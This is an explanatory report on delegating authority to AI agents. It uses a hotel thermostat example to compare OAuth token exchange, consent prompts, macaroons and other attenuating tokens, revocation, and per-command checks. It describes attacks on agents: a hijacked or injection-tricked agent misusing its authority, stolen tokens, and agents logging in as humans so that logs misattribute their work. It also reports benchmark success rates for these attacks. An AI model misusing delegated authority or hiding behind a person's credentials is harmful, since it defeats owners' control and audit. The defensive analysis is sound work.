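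The assistant needs one of the guest's tokens to make the exchange. If the thermostat accepted that token, the assistant could skip the exchange and impersonate the guest. The "aud" field can prevent this by specifying where the token is meant to be used. In an example by Jones and colleagues, the subject token, which here would be the guest's, is meant only for the authorization server. If a hotel did the same, the thermostat would reject that token.

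The "may_act" field can't hold the guest's 22 °C limit, because it only identifies the party allowed to act for the guest. The hotel's server has to store the limit from the consent page and write it into the new token.

If the assistant brings in the energy-saving agent, a further token can list that agent as the current actor, with the assistant nested inside its entry as an earlier actor. The nested entries are only a history, because Jones and colleagues require the receiving system to ignore earlier actors when it decides whether to allow a command. The limit of 20 to 21 °C must therefore appear in the main part of the token, and something other than the history must ensure that each new token grants narrower permissions than the last.

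Jones and colleagues also leave the details of the tokens and the trust between the parties to whoever builds the system. Two hotel chains could both follow RFC 8693 and still describe a temperature range differently, so an assistant would need to handle each chain's format.

### Three tokens for the user, the agent and the delegation

The only information about the assistant that the example token contains is an identifier. South and colleagues propose a set of three tokens that would provide the hotel with more.

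- The user's ID token is the one that ordinary online sign-in already uses. An OpenID provider, a service that vouches for people's identities, issues and signs it.
- The agent ID token identifies the agent. It can also describe what the agent is able to do and where it falls short.
- The delegation token authorizes this agent to act for this user. It refers to the other two tokens, sets an expiry time or other conditions, and can state the agent's goal and limits. The user signs it.

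The user first signs in to the OpenID provider and registers the agent there, though the agent's maker could automate the registration. A hotel that trusts the provider can then verify all three tokens.

South and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show why a service needs a description of the agent. A physician's AI assistant that can read only text logs in to a telemedicine portal with the physician's ordinary credentials and receives a patient's full records, including a video assessment. The assistant bases its diagnosis on the text, and the physician overlooks a standard note that some information went unused. If the portal had received a description of the agent's limits, it could have asked a human to watch the video. This remedy depends on the agent's maker describing the product honestly. A hotel would be unwise to let an assistant operate a door solely because its agent ID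 token listed the ability to operate locks.

The main difference from the previous example is that the guest signs the delegation, whereas the hotel signed the token. In a dispute, the guest's signature is better evidence of what the guest wanted than the hotel's own database. But a guest can sign a delegation for 30 °C as easily as one for 22 °C, so the hotel must still check that the guest was entitled to grant that permission.

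The instruction "Keep me comfortable and don't waste energy" still has to be turned into numbers. South and colleagues propose that a language model draft a formal rule from the user's words. The user would then correct and approve the rule, and conventional software would enforce it. In their example, a user lets an agent read and write the folders for one project but not the financial folders. They recommend rules about resources, such as folders or thermostats, over rules about tasks, because software can list resources but can't reliably decide whether an action counts as "keeping the guest comfortable". With such a rule in place, an attacker who tricked the assistant in room 412 could still hold the room at 22 °C all night but could not raise it to 23 °C or open the door.

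### User-Managed Access starts from the owner's policy

In the ordinary OAuth flow, the person using the assistant gives consent. In 2018 the Kantara Initiative, an identity industry group, published an OAuth extension called User-Managed Access (UMA) 2.0, which treats the resource owner and the person who wants access as separate parties. The owner writes a policy in advance and doesn't have to be available when a request comes in.

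The hotel would be the resource owner under UMA, and its policy might let any registered guest set the temperature of their own room, within the hotel's range, until checkout. When the assistant contacts the thermostat system without a token, the system obtains a "permission ticket" from the authorization server and passes it to the assistant. The assistant sends the ticket to that server, which requires proof that the user is the registered guest in room 412. If the proof satisfies the hotel's policy, the server issues a token.

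UMA correctly describes who owns the thermostat, and it spares the front desk from approving every guest's assistant. It handles the guest's grant less well. The hotel can set conditions for the guest and the assistant, but the guest has no standard way to tell the hotel that the assistant must stay below 22 °C. A hotel could combine the two approaches by using a UMA-style policy for its own grant and a consent page for the guest's.

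South and colleagues suggest a different use for UMA, in which the user is the owner and the AI agents are the resources. A user with several agents could then set one rule for all of them. That would help a guest who uses one assistant for travel and another for work, but the hotel would still have to set the policy for its thermostat.

### Crossing from one organisation to another

A consent page works between organisations, but a guest who stays at thirty hotels a year must go through it at each one. The hotel could instead rely on a statement from a company that already knows the guest.

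*OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for carrying a user's permission into another organization's system. The assistant finds the hotel's authorization server, then asks its own company's server for a grant addressed to the hotel's server. The company's server checks the request and returns a signed grant, which lasts only sixty seconds in one example. The assistant presents the grant to the hotel's server, receives an access token, and uses it at the thermostat, which accepts only tokens issued by the hotel.

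The hotel's server verifies the grant with the assistant company's public key, so the hotel must decide beforehand to trust that company. This trust matters because the company's server may add, remove or change information about the user when it writes the grant. The hotel's server must also reject a grant if it can't tell who the user is. The assistant company may identify the user only by an account number, which the hotel can't match to a guest until somebody connects it to a booking.

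Schwenkschuster and colleagues recommend addressing each grant to one server. Otherwise a hotel could take the grant it received from a guest's assistant and present it to an airline that trusts the same company.

A large hotel chain could make arrangements with the few companies that supply most assistants, but a guesthouse with ten rooms could not investigate every company whose software a guest might bring. The OpenID Foundation group reported that organisations now maintain lists of approved parties and exchange keys by hand, which does not scale. It recommended frameworks in which a recognised authority vouches for many organisations at once, and gave its own standard, OpenID Federation, as one example. Until the guesthouse joins such a framework, the consent page is its best option.

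### The employer's identity server decides

Employers have an advantage over hotels here, because they already run a server that both sides trust. Staff sign in to the employer's identity server once and can then open the company's email, payroll and other applications, even when outside vendors run them. Parecki and colleagues extend this arrangement to cover programs that request data, as well as people who sign in.

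When one application requests a user's data from another through ordinary OAuth, the two connect directly, and the employer's identity server has no record of the connection. An employee could connect an assistant to the payroll system by clicking "Allow", and the employer's security staff might never know.

Under the Identity Assertion Authorization Grant, the employee signs in to the assistant through the employer's identity server, and the assistant receives a signed statement of who the employee is. The assistant sends that statement back to the identity server and requests a grant addressed to the payroll vendor. The server checks whether the employer allows this assistant to use payroll on employees' behalf, and with which permissions. If so, it issues the grant, and the assistant presents it to the vendor's authorization server, which issues an access token without showing the employee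 a consent page for payroll.

The vendor's server can also reject the grant or issue narrower permissions, so an assistant needs both the employer's approval and the vendor's. Parecki and colleagues still call the employee the resource owner. This term fits the employee even less well than it fit the hotel guest, because the employee neither owns the payroll system nor decides whether the assistant gets access.

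The employer's refusal may not keep an unapproved assistant out of payroll. In the appendix on AI agents, an agent first tries to get a token silently through the employer's server, where the vendor supports this, and otherwise falls back on an ordinary consent page at the vendor. To block the assistant, the employer must also get the vendor to turn off that page for company accounts.

The design also fits some personal agents poorly. Parecki and colleagues recommend it only for "confidential" clients, which are programs that can keep a credential secret, usually because they run on a company's servers. They direct other programs to the ordinary consent page. Those programs would normally include an assistant that runs entirely on an employee's own laptop, which is the kind of agent an employer has the most trouble supervising.

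Parecki and colleagues also let a client submit an actor token, but they leave the rules for handling it to later work, including whether the grant should contain an "act" field at all. The payroll vendor would therefore see which application made the request but might get no standard statement of which agent was acting. Parecki and colleagues warn that, without such rules, a client could pair a genuine employee's token with an unrelated agent's token and make that agent appear to have more authority than it does. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to describe actors across organisations, and *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for validating a whole chain of them.

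### What employers did in 2026

The OpenID Foundation group wrote in March 2026 that the most pressing threat was "credential sharing between humans and agents". Its members reported private equity firms whose AI assistants examined companies before a merger by logging in to document stores and email as one of the partners, and insurers whose agents decided claims while logged in as human adjusters. In both cases the logs showed a person doing the work. The group also described employees who ran agents on their own machines and unknowingly gave them access to company email and files. Most organisations had no tools to prevent this.

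These accounts come from identity specialists, many of whom work for companies that sell remedies, and the group gave no figures for how common the practices were. But the accounts are consistent with the time pressure on security teams, who told the group they had only days to connect agents to company systems. Reusing an existing password or key is faster than setting up delegation.

Software suppliers responded by giving employers central control. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, each reached through an "MCP server". According to South, its first version had no authentication, and its developers later settled on OAuth with the hashed secret described above. In June 2026, *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) announced a stable extension that lets an organisation manage access to all its MCP servers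 through one login. The extension uses the grant designed by Parecki and colleagues. Carleton named repeated consent prompts as one of the biggest complaints from workplaces, and listed Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta among the extension's adopters.

Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes consent by each user as "ideal" for consumer applications, because it gives people control over what can access their data, while in a company the IT or security team sets the policy. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, calls the organisation's identity server the "authoritative decision-maker" for access. That description is accurate only if the company has closed the ordinary consent route.

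Central control is easy to defend for the company's own records, but less so for employees' personal data in the payroll system, such as bank details or a request for medical leave. The employer could let an assistant read this data without the employee ever seeing a prompt. A sensible employer would keep a separate consent step for it, which the design allows.

### Asking the user again

An assistant sometimes needs a permission that nobody gave it in advance. Suppose the guest in room 412 is out at dinner and the assistant tries to set the room to 23 °C for a cold night. It can't show the guest a login page, because the guest isn't using the assistant at that moment.

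With Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), the assistant asks the authorization server for the extra permission, and the server sends a prompt to the guest's phone. The prompt can include a short message about the action, such as "Raise room 412 to 23 °C tonight?" The assistant continues with other work while it waits. As South explains, it can check periodically for the answer, receive a notice that the answer is ready, or receive the full result directly.

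The main objection is consent fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts tend to approve them without reading. In South's example, a marketing analyst tells an agent to move an advertising budget to wherever it attracts the most clicks. The agent may make hundreds of changes within seconds, too many for any analyst to consider each one. The OpenID Foundation group also objects that people "rubber-stamp" requests. A prompt that people approve automatically is arguably worse than no prompt, because the log then shows that a human agreed.

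The objection is persuasive against asking about every action, but much weaker against asking only about exceptions. If the energy-saving agent adjusted the thermostat every five minutes for two hours, the guest would get 24 prompts, and few people would read the twentieth. A guest who approved a range of 20 to 21 °C once would get another prompt only if an agent requested a temperature outside it. South recommends this combination of a policy for routine actions and CIBA for unusual or risky ones.

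Someone must then decide which actions are unusual. South and colleagues warn that a system that gets this wrong will either ask the user too often or let a critical action through. For the thermostat, any setting outside the approved range can count as unusual. For the door of room 412, a hotel could reasonably ask the guest to confirm every request, because guests are rarely away when they need their own door opened and would want to know about a request made at three in the morning.

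Employers can avoid consent fatigue by deciding for their staff. A hotel can't grant the guest's half of the permission, because it has no right to decide how much the guest trusts the assistant.

### Which standards are finished

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes the OAuth standards and develops them through drafts, which expire after six months unless their authors renew them. An individual draft is a proposal that no working group has adopted.

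| Specification | Authors or publisher | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Token Exchange (RFC 8693) | Jones and colleagues | IETF standard since January 2020 |
| UMA 2.0 | Kantara Initiative | Published in 2018 |
| CIBA | OpenID Foundation | Published in 2021 |
| Identity chaining | Schwenkschuster and colleagues | Approved and waiting for an editor before publication, 24 October 2026 |
| Identity Assertion Authorization Grant | Parecki and colleagues | Working-group draft on 22 October 2026; version 04 was due to lapse on 22 November |
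| Actor profile | McGuinness | Individual draft, due to lapse on 1 November 2026 |
| Actor chains | Prasad and colleagues | Individual draft, due to lapse on 17 December 2026 |
| MCP's extension for employers | Carleton | Stable since 18 June 2026 |
| Guidance on agent identity | US National Institute of Standards and Technology | No guideline as of November 2026 |

A new version of MCP tightened its authorization rules on 28 July 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits, four times as many as at the start of the year. Companies are therefore building on the extension for employers while the IETF can still change the grant it depends on.

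A hotel could accept guests' assistants today using published standards, as long as each guest logged in and consented at that hotel. The unfinished work mostly concerns requests that arrive without that login, and how to describe the agent that sends them. South points out that MCP's rules govern only the connection between the assistant and an MCP server, while the server's own access to the system behind it often depends on custom code. If the hotel put its thermostats behind an MCP server that used one master password for every room, the token could correctly limit the assistant to room 412 and 22 °C, but the token would never reach the thermostat.

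## How authority is narrowed, passed on and withdrawn

Token Exchange can record the chain of delegation in a token, but that record doesn't limit what anyone is allowed to do. Suppose a token correctly names the guest, the assistant and the energy-saving agent but allows 18 to 24 °C. The energy-saving agent then has the guest's full range, even though the assistant meant to give it only 20 to 21 °C. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) argues that the permission itself should narrow with each delegation.

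Engineers call this shrinking attenuation. Some tokens let their holders do it themselves, while other systems leave it to a trusted server.

### A macaroon for room 412

A macaroon is a token that any holder can restrict further without contacting its issuer. Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced the design in 2014. It uses HMAC, a function that produces a short signature from a secret key and a message. Anyone with the key can recompute the signature, but nobody can derive the key from it. In a macaroon, each signature becomes the key for the next one.

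Let K be a secret key that the hotel keeps. Suppose the assistant brings in the energy-saving agent at 20:00 on 6 December, the evening before the guest is due to leave. The signatures are:

- s₀ = HMAC(K, token identifier)
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "room 412, 18 to 24 °C, until 11:00 on 7 December")
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "19 to 22 °C")
- s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "20 to 21 °C, until 22:00 on 6 December")

The hotel computes s₀ and s₁. It gives the guest's app the identifier, the hotel's restriction and s₁, but keeps s₀ to itself. The app adds the guest's restriction, computes s₂ and gives the assistant everything except s₁. The assistant then adds its own restriction in the same way, so the energy-saving agent receives the identifier, all three restrictions and s₃.

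The energy-saving agent attaches this macaroon to each command. The thermostat system recomputes the chain from K and compares the result with s₃. If they match, the system tests the command against every restriction. At 21:00, a request for 20 °C passes all of them, but a request for 22 °C fails the assistant's restriction.

If the energy-saving agent deleted that restriction from its copy, the system would recompute the chain only as far as s₂ and require s₂ as the signature. The agent has s₃ and would have to run HMAC backwards to get s₂. It can't change "21" to "22" either, because it would need s₂ to compute a signature that matches the new wording.

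The agent can add a restriction by using s₃ as the key for another signature. It would gain nothing by adding "15 to 30 °C", because a command must still satisfy all the earlier restrictions. The macaroon therefore enforces the nested rule without anyone having to calculate an intersection.

A macaroon prevents holders from widening their authority, but it doesn't require them to narrow it before passing it on. A careless assistant could pass on its own macaroon unchanged, which would give the energy-saving agent the assistant's full range of 19 to 22 °C until 11:00 the next morning. The hotel couldn't tell, because the copy would be identical to the original. A thief who copied the macaroon could use it too.

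### What the thermostat must know

The thermostat system needs K to check a macaroon, and anyone who has K can also issue new macaroons. If 200 thermostats all stored K, somebody who extracted it from one of them could make macaroons for every room. The hotel could instead give each room's thermostat a different key, or keep K on a single server that all the thermostats contact.

Biscuit, a later design, avoids this problem with pairs of keys. A private key makes signatures and the matching public key checks them. The hotel signs the first block of the token with its private key. This block contains the guest's limits and a new public key, and the hotel gives the guest's app the matching private key. The app uses that key to sign a second block, which contains the assistant's limits and another new public key. It then gives the assistant the token and only the newest private key. The assistant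 repeats the process for the energy-saving agent.

The energy-saving agent can't remove the last block without the private key that the assistant used to sign it, and the assistant kept that key. The thermostat needs only the hotel's public key to check the whole token, so someone who took the thermostat apart would find nothing they could use to create a token. The drawback is that these tokens are larger and slower to check, which matters little for heating but may matter for a small battery-powered lock.

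Anyone who steals a Biscuit along with its newest private key can still use it. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes tokens that the issuer ties to a particular program's key. That program can use its key to sign a narrower token, tied to another program's key, without contacting the authorization server. The hotel would check the whole chain, and a thief could not use a stolen token without the key it is tied to.

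### Leaving the narrowing to a server

A hotel may prefer that a server issue every token, so that the hotel knows which agents are involved. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft by engineers at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, proposes adding a signed record to the token each time one agent delegates to another. The record identifies the agent giving authority, the agent receiving it and the time, and it can include the permission passed on. The authorization server signs the record and must refuse to widen a permission. The draft recommends that the agent giving authority sign the record too, so that a compromised server can't invent a delegation.

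However, the draft makes the permission in each record optional. The smallest version of the token contains the names, the times, a short description of each step, and only the final permission. The hotel would again have a signed history and would have to trust that the server had narrowed the permission correctly.

Even complete records can't show that the user agreed to the permission at the start of the chain. In the draft's longest example, a user approves the words "Allow shopping assistant to manage cart". The assistant passes on permission for both cart and inventory operations, and a note in the token records that the user mentioned only the cart. The next agent correctly narrows this to checking the stock of one item. All the signatures are valid, although the first permission was broader than the words the user approved. The same could happen in room 412 if the assistant interpreted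 "Keep me comfortable" as permission to change the lighting.

Liu and colleagues therefore propose that the server ask the user before an agent delegates to a new agent, attempts something risky or crosses into another organisation. The energy-saving agent is new and may come from another company, so the guest would probably be asked. The guest could also approve such delegations in advance, for instance by letting the assistant use any agent from one company for heating.

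In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) built and tested such a server, which they call a broker. It issues every narrower token and checks every command. They compared it with a simple system in which all agents share one powerful credential and the language model decides what to allow. They tried four attacks on each: tricking an agent into misusing its authority, stealing a token, gaining extra permissions and taking over a sub-agent. All four succeeded against the simple system and failed against the broker.

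Dantuluri and Sundi then simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker had taken over a sub-agent. With the shared credential, the sub-agent could perform all 8,100 actions in the test environment. With the broker, it could perform only those in the task it had received, an average of 1.5. They acknowledge that the size of this gap depends on the size of the environment they chose. The more useful result is that, with the broker, adding actions to the environment didn't increase the number the sub-agent could misuse.

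The broker also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens in a test. This is good evidence against simple coding errors, but it adds little to what is known about HMAC, since nobody could guess a full-length signature in 200,000 attempts. An attacker who could pass as the victim's program succeeded with a stolen token, so the design depends on identifying programs reliably. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells a related product, and they haven't released the broker's code or tested the broker with a live model.

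They also found that, by default, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three frameworks for building agents, met none of the eight security requirements, which include narrowing authority at each step and being able to withdraw it. The Model Context Protocol met some, but it had no rule for narrowing authority from agent to agent. A developer who connects an assistant to an energy-saving agent therefore has to add that rule.

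### How much narrowing protects against a hijacked agent

Muruaga gives each agent a scope with four parts: the resources it may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D) and the combinations of actions it may not perform (X). When one agent delegates to another, a system outside the model combines the two scopes:

(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

Authority can change only by reducing permissions or adding prohibitions. The main addition to ordinary narrowing is that certain combinations of actions are prohibited. An agent may have good reasons to read confidential files and to send email, but if it does both, it can send the files to a stranger.

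To test this without relying on a model's judgement, Muruaga assumed that an attacker had already taken control. The test inserted a harmful action straight after the agent's first legitimate one, using attacks from the public benchmark AgentDojo. The protection stopped every attempt to send out data or money, whereas 75 to 100% succeeded without it, depending on the setting. In 99 further scenarios with chains of two to eight steps, the system made the expected decision every time.

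The protection depended heavily on the list of prohibited combinations being complete. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, it blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but 39.9% succeeded after Muruaga removed a single pair of actions from the list. Even with the full list, 60.4% of InjecAgent's 510 attacks that needed only one permitted action succeeded.

The protection also reduced the amount of legitimate work agents completed. Across 949 AgentDojo cases, the share of users' tasks completed fell by 8.6 percentage points when the test simulated a person approving risky actions, and by 13.9 points when the system refused those actions outright. On an otherwise idle laptop, 99% of the checks took no more than 0.24 milliseconds.

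The remaining attacks are the ones relevant to room 412. The thermostat agents need only one type of action, so a list of prohibited combinations can't protect the guest from a badly chosen temperature. Muruaga's system also leaves the details of an action, such as the number of degrees, to other checks. The hotel would still need something like the macaroon's numerical limits, and even these would let a hijacked energy-saving agent hold the room at 21 °C when the guest wanted 20 °C.

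### Limits on depth, time, uses and spending

A depth limit caps how many times agents can pass authority on. Liu and colleagues recommend a default of five steps, partly because each step adds a record of 500 to 1,000 bytes. Five records can total 5 kilobytes, and many web servers accept only about 8 kilobytes of such information with a request. The hotel could set a limit of two steps, which would allow authority to reach the assistant and then the energy-saving agent, but no agent after that.

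*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that reports no experiments, proposes a finer control called a meta-permission, which sets the permissions an agent may give to others. In room 412, for example, a guest may open the door but may not issue keys. A plain macaroon can't enforce that rule, because anyone can copy a macaroon. A token tied to one program's key can stop others from using the token directly, but that program can still forward their requests as its own. The hotel would need another rule to prevent the assistant from becoming a confused deputy.

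Each delegation can also reduce how much damage an agent may do. Muruaga scores each resource from 0 to 1 for the harm its misuse could cause, and by default multiplies an agent's ceiling on that score by 0.7 at each step. If the user starts with a ceiling of 1, the next three agents have ceilings of 0.7, 0.49 and 0.343. The second agent could use a shared team document that scores 0.40, but the third could not. None of them could use a customer's personal record, which scores 0.72. Any harm score that earlier agents have used up also counts against later ones. The 0.7 is a convention, and an organisation would have to choose its own scores with care.

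Time limits are simpler, because a device with an accurate clock can check a deadline without contacting anyone. Limits on the number of uses are harder. If the assistant may change the temperature ten times a night, the thermostat can keep count. But if a token is good for one use at either of two doors, and an agent gives a copy to another agent, each door may accept it once unless the doors share a counter, even if the token is a macaroon marked "one use only".

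Spending has the same problem, and lost messages make it worse. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a user authorises two payments and a coordinating agent assigns one each to workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends its payment, but the reply gets lost. The coordinator decides that A has failed and gives A's allowance to B, which makes a second payment. Then A's original payment goes through. The agents have made three payments, although the coordinator never had more than two assigned at once.

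Zhu and Wang would count A's payment against the budget until the payment system confirmed whether it had happened, even after a long silence. They also prove that agents cut off from one another can't safely share an undivided budget, since each might spend it. Dividing the budget in advance prevents overspending, but one agent may then run out while another has money it doesn't need.

For payments by agents, Tomašev and colleagues point to AP2, a payment protocol that uses signed mandates to limit what an agent can spend for someone. They note that AP2 can't check the quality of the work before releasing payment and has no built-in way to get the money back. The spending limit therefore restricts how much a user can lose, but it doesn't make a bad purchase less likely.

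A single approval can be narrower than any of these limits. Muruaga ties an approval to one exact action, including its target and details, and lets the agent use it once. If the guest approved 23 °C for room 412, the assistant could not use that approval to set 24 °C or to set 23 °C again the next night.

### When two organisations describe permissions differently

A server can issue a narrower permission only if it can tell which of two permissions is narrower. This is easy for temperatures on the same scale, because 20 to 21 °C lies inside 19 to 22 °C. It is much harder if the assistant's company offers a permission called "moderate comfort" and the hotel uses degrees. Numbers can also be misread if their units are missing. A limit of 70 is sensible in Fahrenheit, where it means about 21 °C, but in Celsius it would be too high to restrict the room's temperature in practice.

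Liu and colleagues warn that names for users, permissions and policies can mean different things in different organisations, and require whoever connects two systems to translate those names. Translation may not be enough when policies are small programs, because it can be impossible in practice to check whether one arbitrary program always allows less than another. The draft therefore lets the receiving server rely on the sending server's signature. The hotel would then trust another company's opinion of what counts as narrower, which undermines the reason for checking.

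Labels can be wrong even when one person assigns them all. In one of Muruaga's tests, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks succeeded because the system had labeled two data-export tools as data-writing tools. If they had been labeled correctly, a rule against reading data and then sending it out would have blocked both. A hotel and an assistant company that have had no contact are likely to make more such mistakes.

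Macaroons avoid part of the problem, because the thermostat checks each command against each restriction instead of comparing permissions with each other. For example, it checks whether a request for 21 °C falls within "19 to 22 °C". The thermostat must still understand every restriction, though. If the assistant added "eco mode only" and the hotel had no such mode, the safe response would be to refuse every command, so the assistant's helper couldn't control the thermostat.

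Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, agree that narrowing authority requires an ordering of permissions specific to each field, which they leave to whoever writes the policy. Hotels could probably agree on an ordering for heating, where room, temperature and time cover most needs, but one for "help me with my work" is much further off.

### When the guest checks out early

Suppose the guest leaves at 20:30 on 6 December, and the hotel gives room 412 to someone else at 21:00. The energy-saving agent's macaroon expires at 22:00. The assistant's and the guest's expire at 11:00 the next day, fourteen and a half hours after the guest left. All three have valid signatures, so without some form of revocation, the former guest's software could change the temperature while a stranger slept there, and a similar token for the door would be far more dangerous.

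Withdrawing a grant should also end every grant that depends on it:

| Grant withdrawn | Guest | Assistant | Energy-saving agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel to guest | Loses control | Loses control | Loses control |
| Guest to assistant | Keeps control | Loses control | Loses control |
| Assistant to energy-saving agent | Keeps control | Keeps control | Loses control |

Liu and colleagues require the same result for chains of agents, but the thermostat can't act on a withdrawal that hasn't reached it. They call for at least one of three methods: short-lived tokens, a check with the server that issued the token, or a notice when somebody withdraws authority.

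**Short lifetimes.** The draft recommends tokens that last 5 to 15 minutes. If the hotel used five-minute tokens and stopped renewing them at checkout, the last ones would expire within five minutes, or two and a half on average. The energy-saving agent would need 24 tokens for its two hours. If 200 rooms had two agents each, the hotel would issue 80 tokens a minute, a light load for a server. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker took about 5.4 microseconds to issue one, excluding network time.

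The bigger drawback is that the agents depend on a constant connection. If the hotel's server failed for ten minutes, every agent in the building would lose control of the heating, though guests could still turn the dials. With macaroons, the hotel could put the five-minute deadline in its own restriction, which would bind every copy, including those the hotel didn't know about. But each renewal would then have to pass from the guest's app to the assistant and on to the energy-saving agent, so a flat phone battery could cut off both agents.

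If the thermostat checks with the hotel's server before obeying each command, the old tokens stop working almost as soon as the guest checks out. Ibrahim and Li take this further by keeping delegations in a live database instead of fixing them in tokens. An agent may act only if a chain of current delegations connects it to a person who has the permission and the agent has an active session in the right place. When the front desk deletes the guest's permission, the assistant and the energy-saving agent fail the next check, even if their own delegations are still in the database.

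In tests on simulated document and messaging systems with up to about 786,000 entries, adding agents raised the median time for a check by at most 32%, and the slowest median was under 7 milliseconds. Mean times rose more, to 2.2 times the original in the largest case, because a few checks were slow. These delays are negligible for heating. However, the tests ran on one laptop, and the design assumes a central system that all the agents can reach. The assistant's company would have to report its delegation to the hotel before the energy-saving agent could act. The hotel would also see every command, including those sent at night.

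The check becomes slower and less reliable if the hotel has to ask a different company about each step in the chain. Liu and colleagues accept that this may be impractical between organisations, so they let systems use short lifetimes and notices instead.

**Use counts.** A use count limits how many commands an agent can send with an old token, however fast it sends them. An agent sending one command a second could send 300 before a five-minute token expired, but only ten if the token were limited to ten uses. An unused token stays valid, though, so a former guest with one use of a door left could save it until midnight. Use counts therefore need a deadline as well, and the device must store the count where a power cut can't erase it. If the reply to a command is lost, the agent may be unable to determine whether the command counted as a use.

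**Shared security signals.** The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a standard way for organisations to send each other signed notices, for instance that a user's session has ended. It would be useful if the guest dismissed the assistant but stayed in the hotel, or if the assistant's company discovered a security breach. The company could then tell every hotel where the assistant was active to stop accepting its commands. The hotel doesn't need the framework for an early checkout, because the hotel runs both the front desk and the thermostats.

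Cancellation signals allow longer-lived tokens, which keep working if the server fails. But the companies must set up the connection beforehand and agree on how to identify the same guest. Each hotel must also keep a list of cancelled tokens until they expire, and if a signal arrives late, the cancelled token works until then. The signals also reveal to one company something about a person's dealings with another. Short-lived tokens would suit a small guesthouse better.

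Tomašev and colleagues would make some withdrawals automatic. If an agent's reputation suddenly fell or monitoring detected suspicious behaviour, the system would cancel the agent's tokens along the whole chain. This would be faster than waiting for a person, but a false alarm about the assistant would also stop an energy-saving agent further down the chain that had done nothing wrong. That is tolerable for a thermostat, provided it returns to a safe default.

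Many hotel door locks can already withdraw access without a network connection. When the next guest uses a new key card, the lock detects from a number on the card that it is newer and stops accepting the old one. A token could include a similar number for each stay. This requires almost nothing extra, but the old key keeps working until the new guest first opens the door, so the hotel would still need to set a short deadline on each key in case the room stays empty.

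Cancelling a token also leaves in place any changes the agent has already made with it. If the energy-saving agent stored an overnight schedule in the thermostat at 20:15, the schedule would keep running after every token had expired. The hotel should therefore clear stored schedules and reset the temperature at every checkout.

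## How a device checks a command before obeying it

The limits in a token protect people only if a machine applies them before the heating changes. That machine may be the thermostat or a computer that controls all the hotel's thermostats. Either way, it must establish who sent the command and on whose authority before it checks the requested temperature.

### Eight checks in order

Suppose it is 21:00 on 6 December and the guest is still staying in room 412. The assistant holds a token from the hotel's login server for 19 to 22 °C, and the token also contains the assistant's public key. A careful system would handle each command as follows:

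1. Verify the issuer. The token's signature must match the login server's public key. Until the system has checked this, everything else in the token could be a forgery.
2. Confirm the intended recipient. The token must name this hotel's room controls, and room 412 in particular. A token for another hotel in the same chain fails here.
3. Make the sender prove that it holds the key. The assistant signs each command with its private key, and the system checks the signature against the public key in the token. The signature must cover the temperature, or someone who intercepted a request for 20 °C could change it to 22 °C.
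4. Check freshness. The token must be unexpired, the command must be recent (less than 30 seconds old, say), and its serial number must be new. Otherwise an eavesdropper could record a valid command and send it again at midnight.
5. Apply the chain of restrictions. The command must satisfy the limits set by the hotel, the guest and any agent in between.
6. Read the current state. The guest may have checked out early, opened a window or turned the dial a minute ago.
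7. Apply the safety limits. These bind everyone, including the hotel's manager. An air conditioner's compressor may need a few minutes' rest before it restarts, for example, whoever wants cold air.
8. Log the command and its result, including any refusal.

If the assistant requests 22 °C, the command passes the first five checks. The window is shut, nobody has touched the dial since the afternoon, and the heating can safely supply 22 °C. The system logs the command, changes the setting and logs that the change succeeded.

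A minute later the assistant requests 23 °C. The command passes the first four checks but fails the fifth because it exceeds the guest's 22 °C ceiling. The system logs the refusal and should give the assistant the reason, so that the assistant can ask the guest for a higher ceiling. The system should give much less detail to a sender that fails one of the first three checks, because a detailed answer would help a forger correct the mistake.

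The system has to repeat the checks for every command, since a permission can end while the assistant is still connected. *Nexus* (2026), a paper from the company Nexilume Research, tested this with agents that act on people's computers and phones. In six trials, the user withdrew permission after the agent had read something but before it wrote anything, and the system blocked the write every time. Six trials is a small sample, but a single check at the start of the session would have missed the withdrawal in each one.

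Serial numbers also help after a crash. When *Nexus* interrupted agents partway through a task, each task repeated six additions to a file. Keeping a record of completed steps eliminated the repeats and added an average of 0.933 seconds when nothing went wrong. Setting a thermostat to 22 °C twice is harmless, but obeying "one degree warmer" twice raises the setting by two degrees. If the crash comes after the thermostat has acted but before the agent has recorded it, the agent's record can't prevent a repeat, so the thermostat must recognise the repeated serial number itself.

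### A token tied to a face

*Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar, 2026) lists three attacks on a delegation: altering the token, inventing a user or agent, and using a genuine token with a different agent. The first and third checks stop all three attacks, as long as the private keys stay secret. These checks don't establish that a human was present when the delegation began, because anyone who picks up the guest's unlocked phone can use the keys on it.

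Benjamin and colleagues propose combining the agent's identity and permissions with a fresh scan of the user's face to make a scrambled token. Only an identity provider holding an earlier scan of the same face can unscramble it. In their best test, the method accepted 96% of genuine matches and no false ones. Rejecting one genuine scan in 25 would be tolerable for rare requests but irritating for frequent ones, such as adjusting a thermostat.

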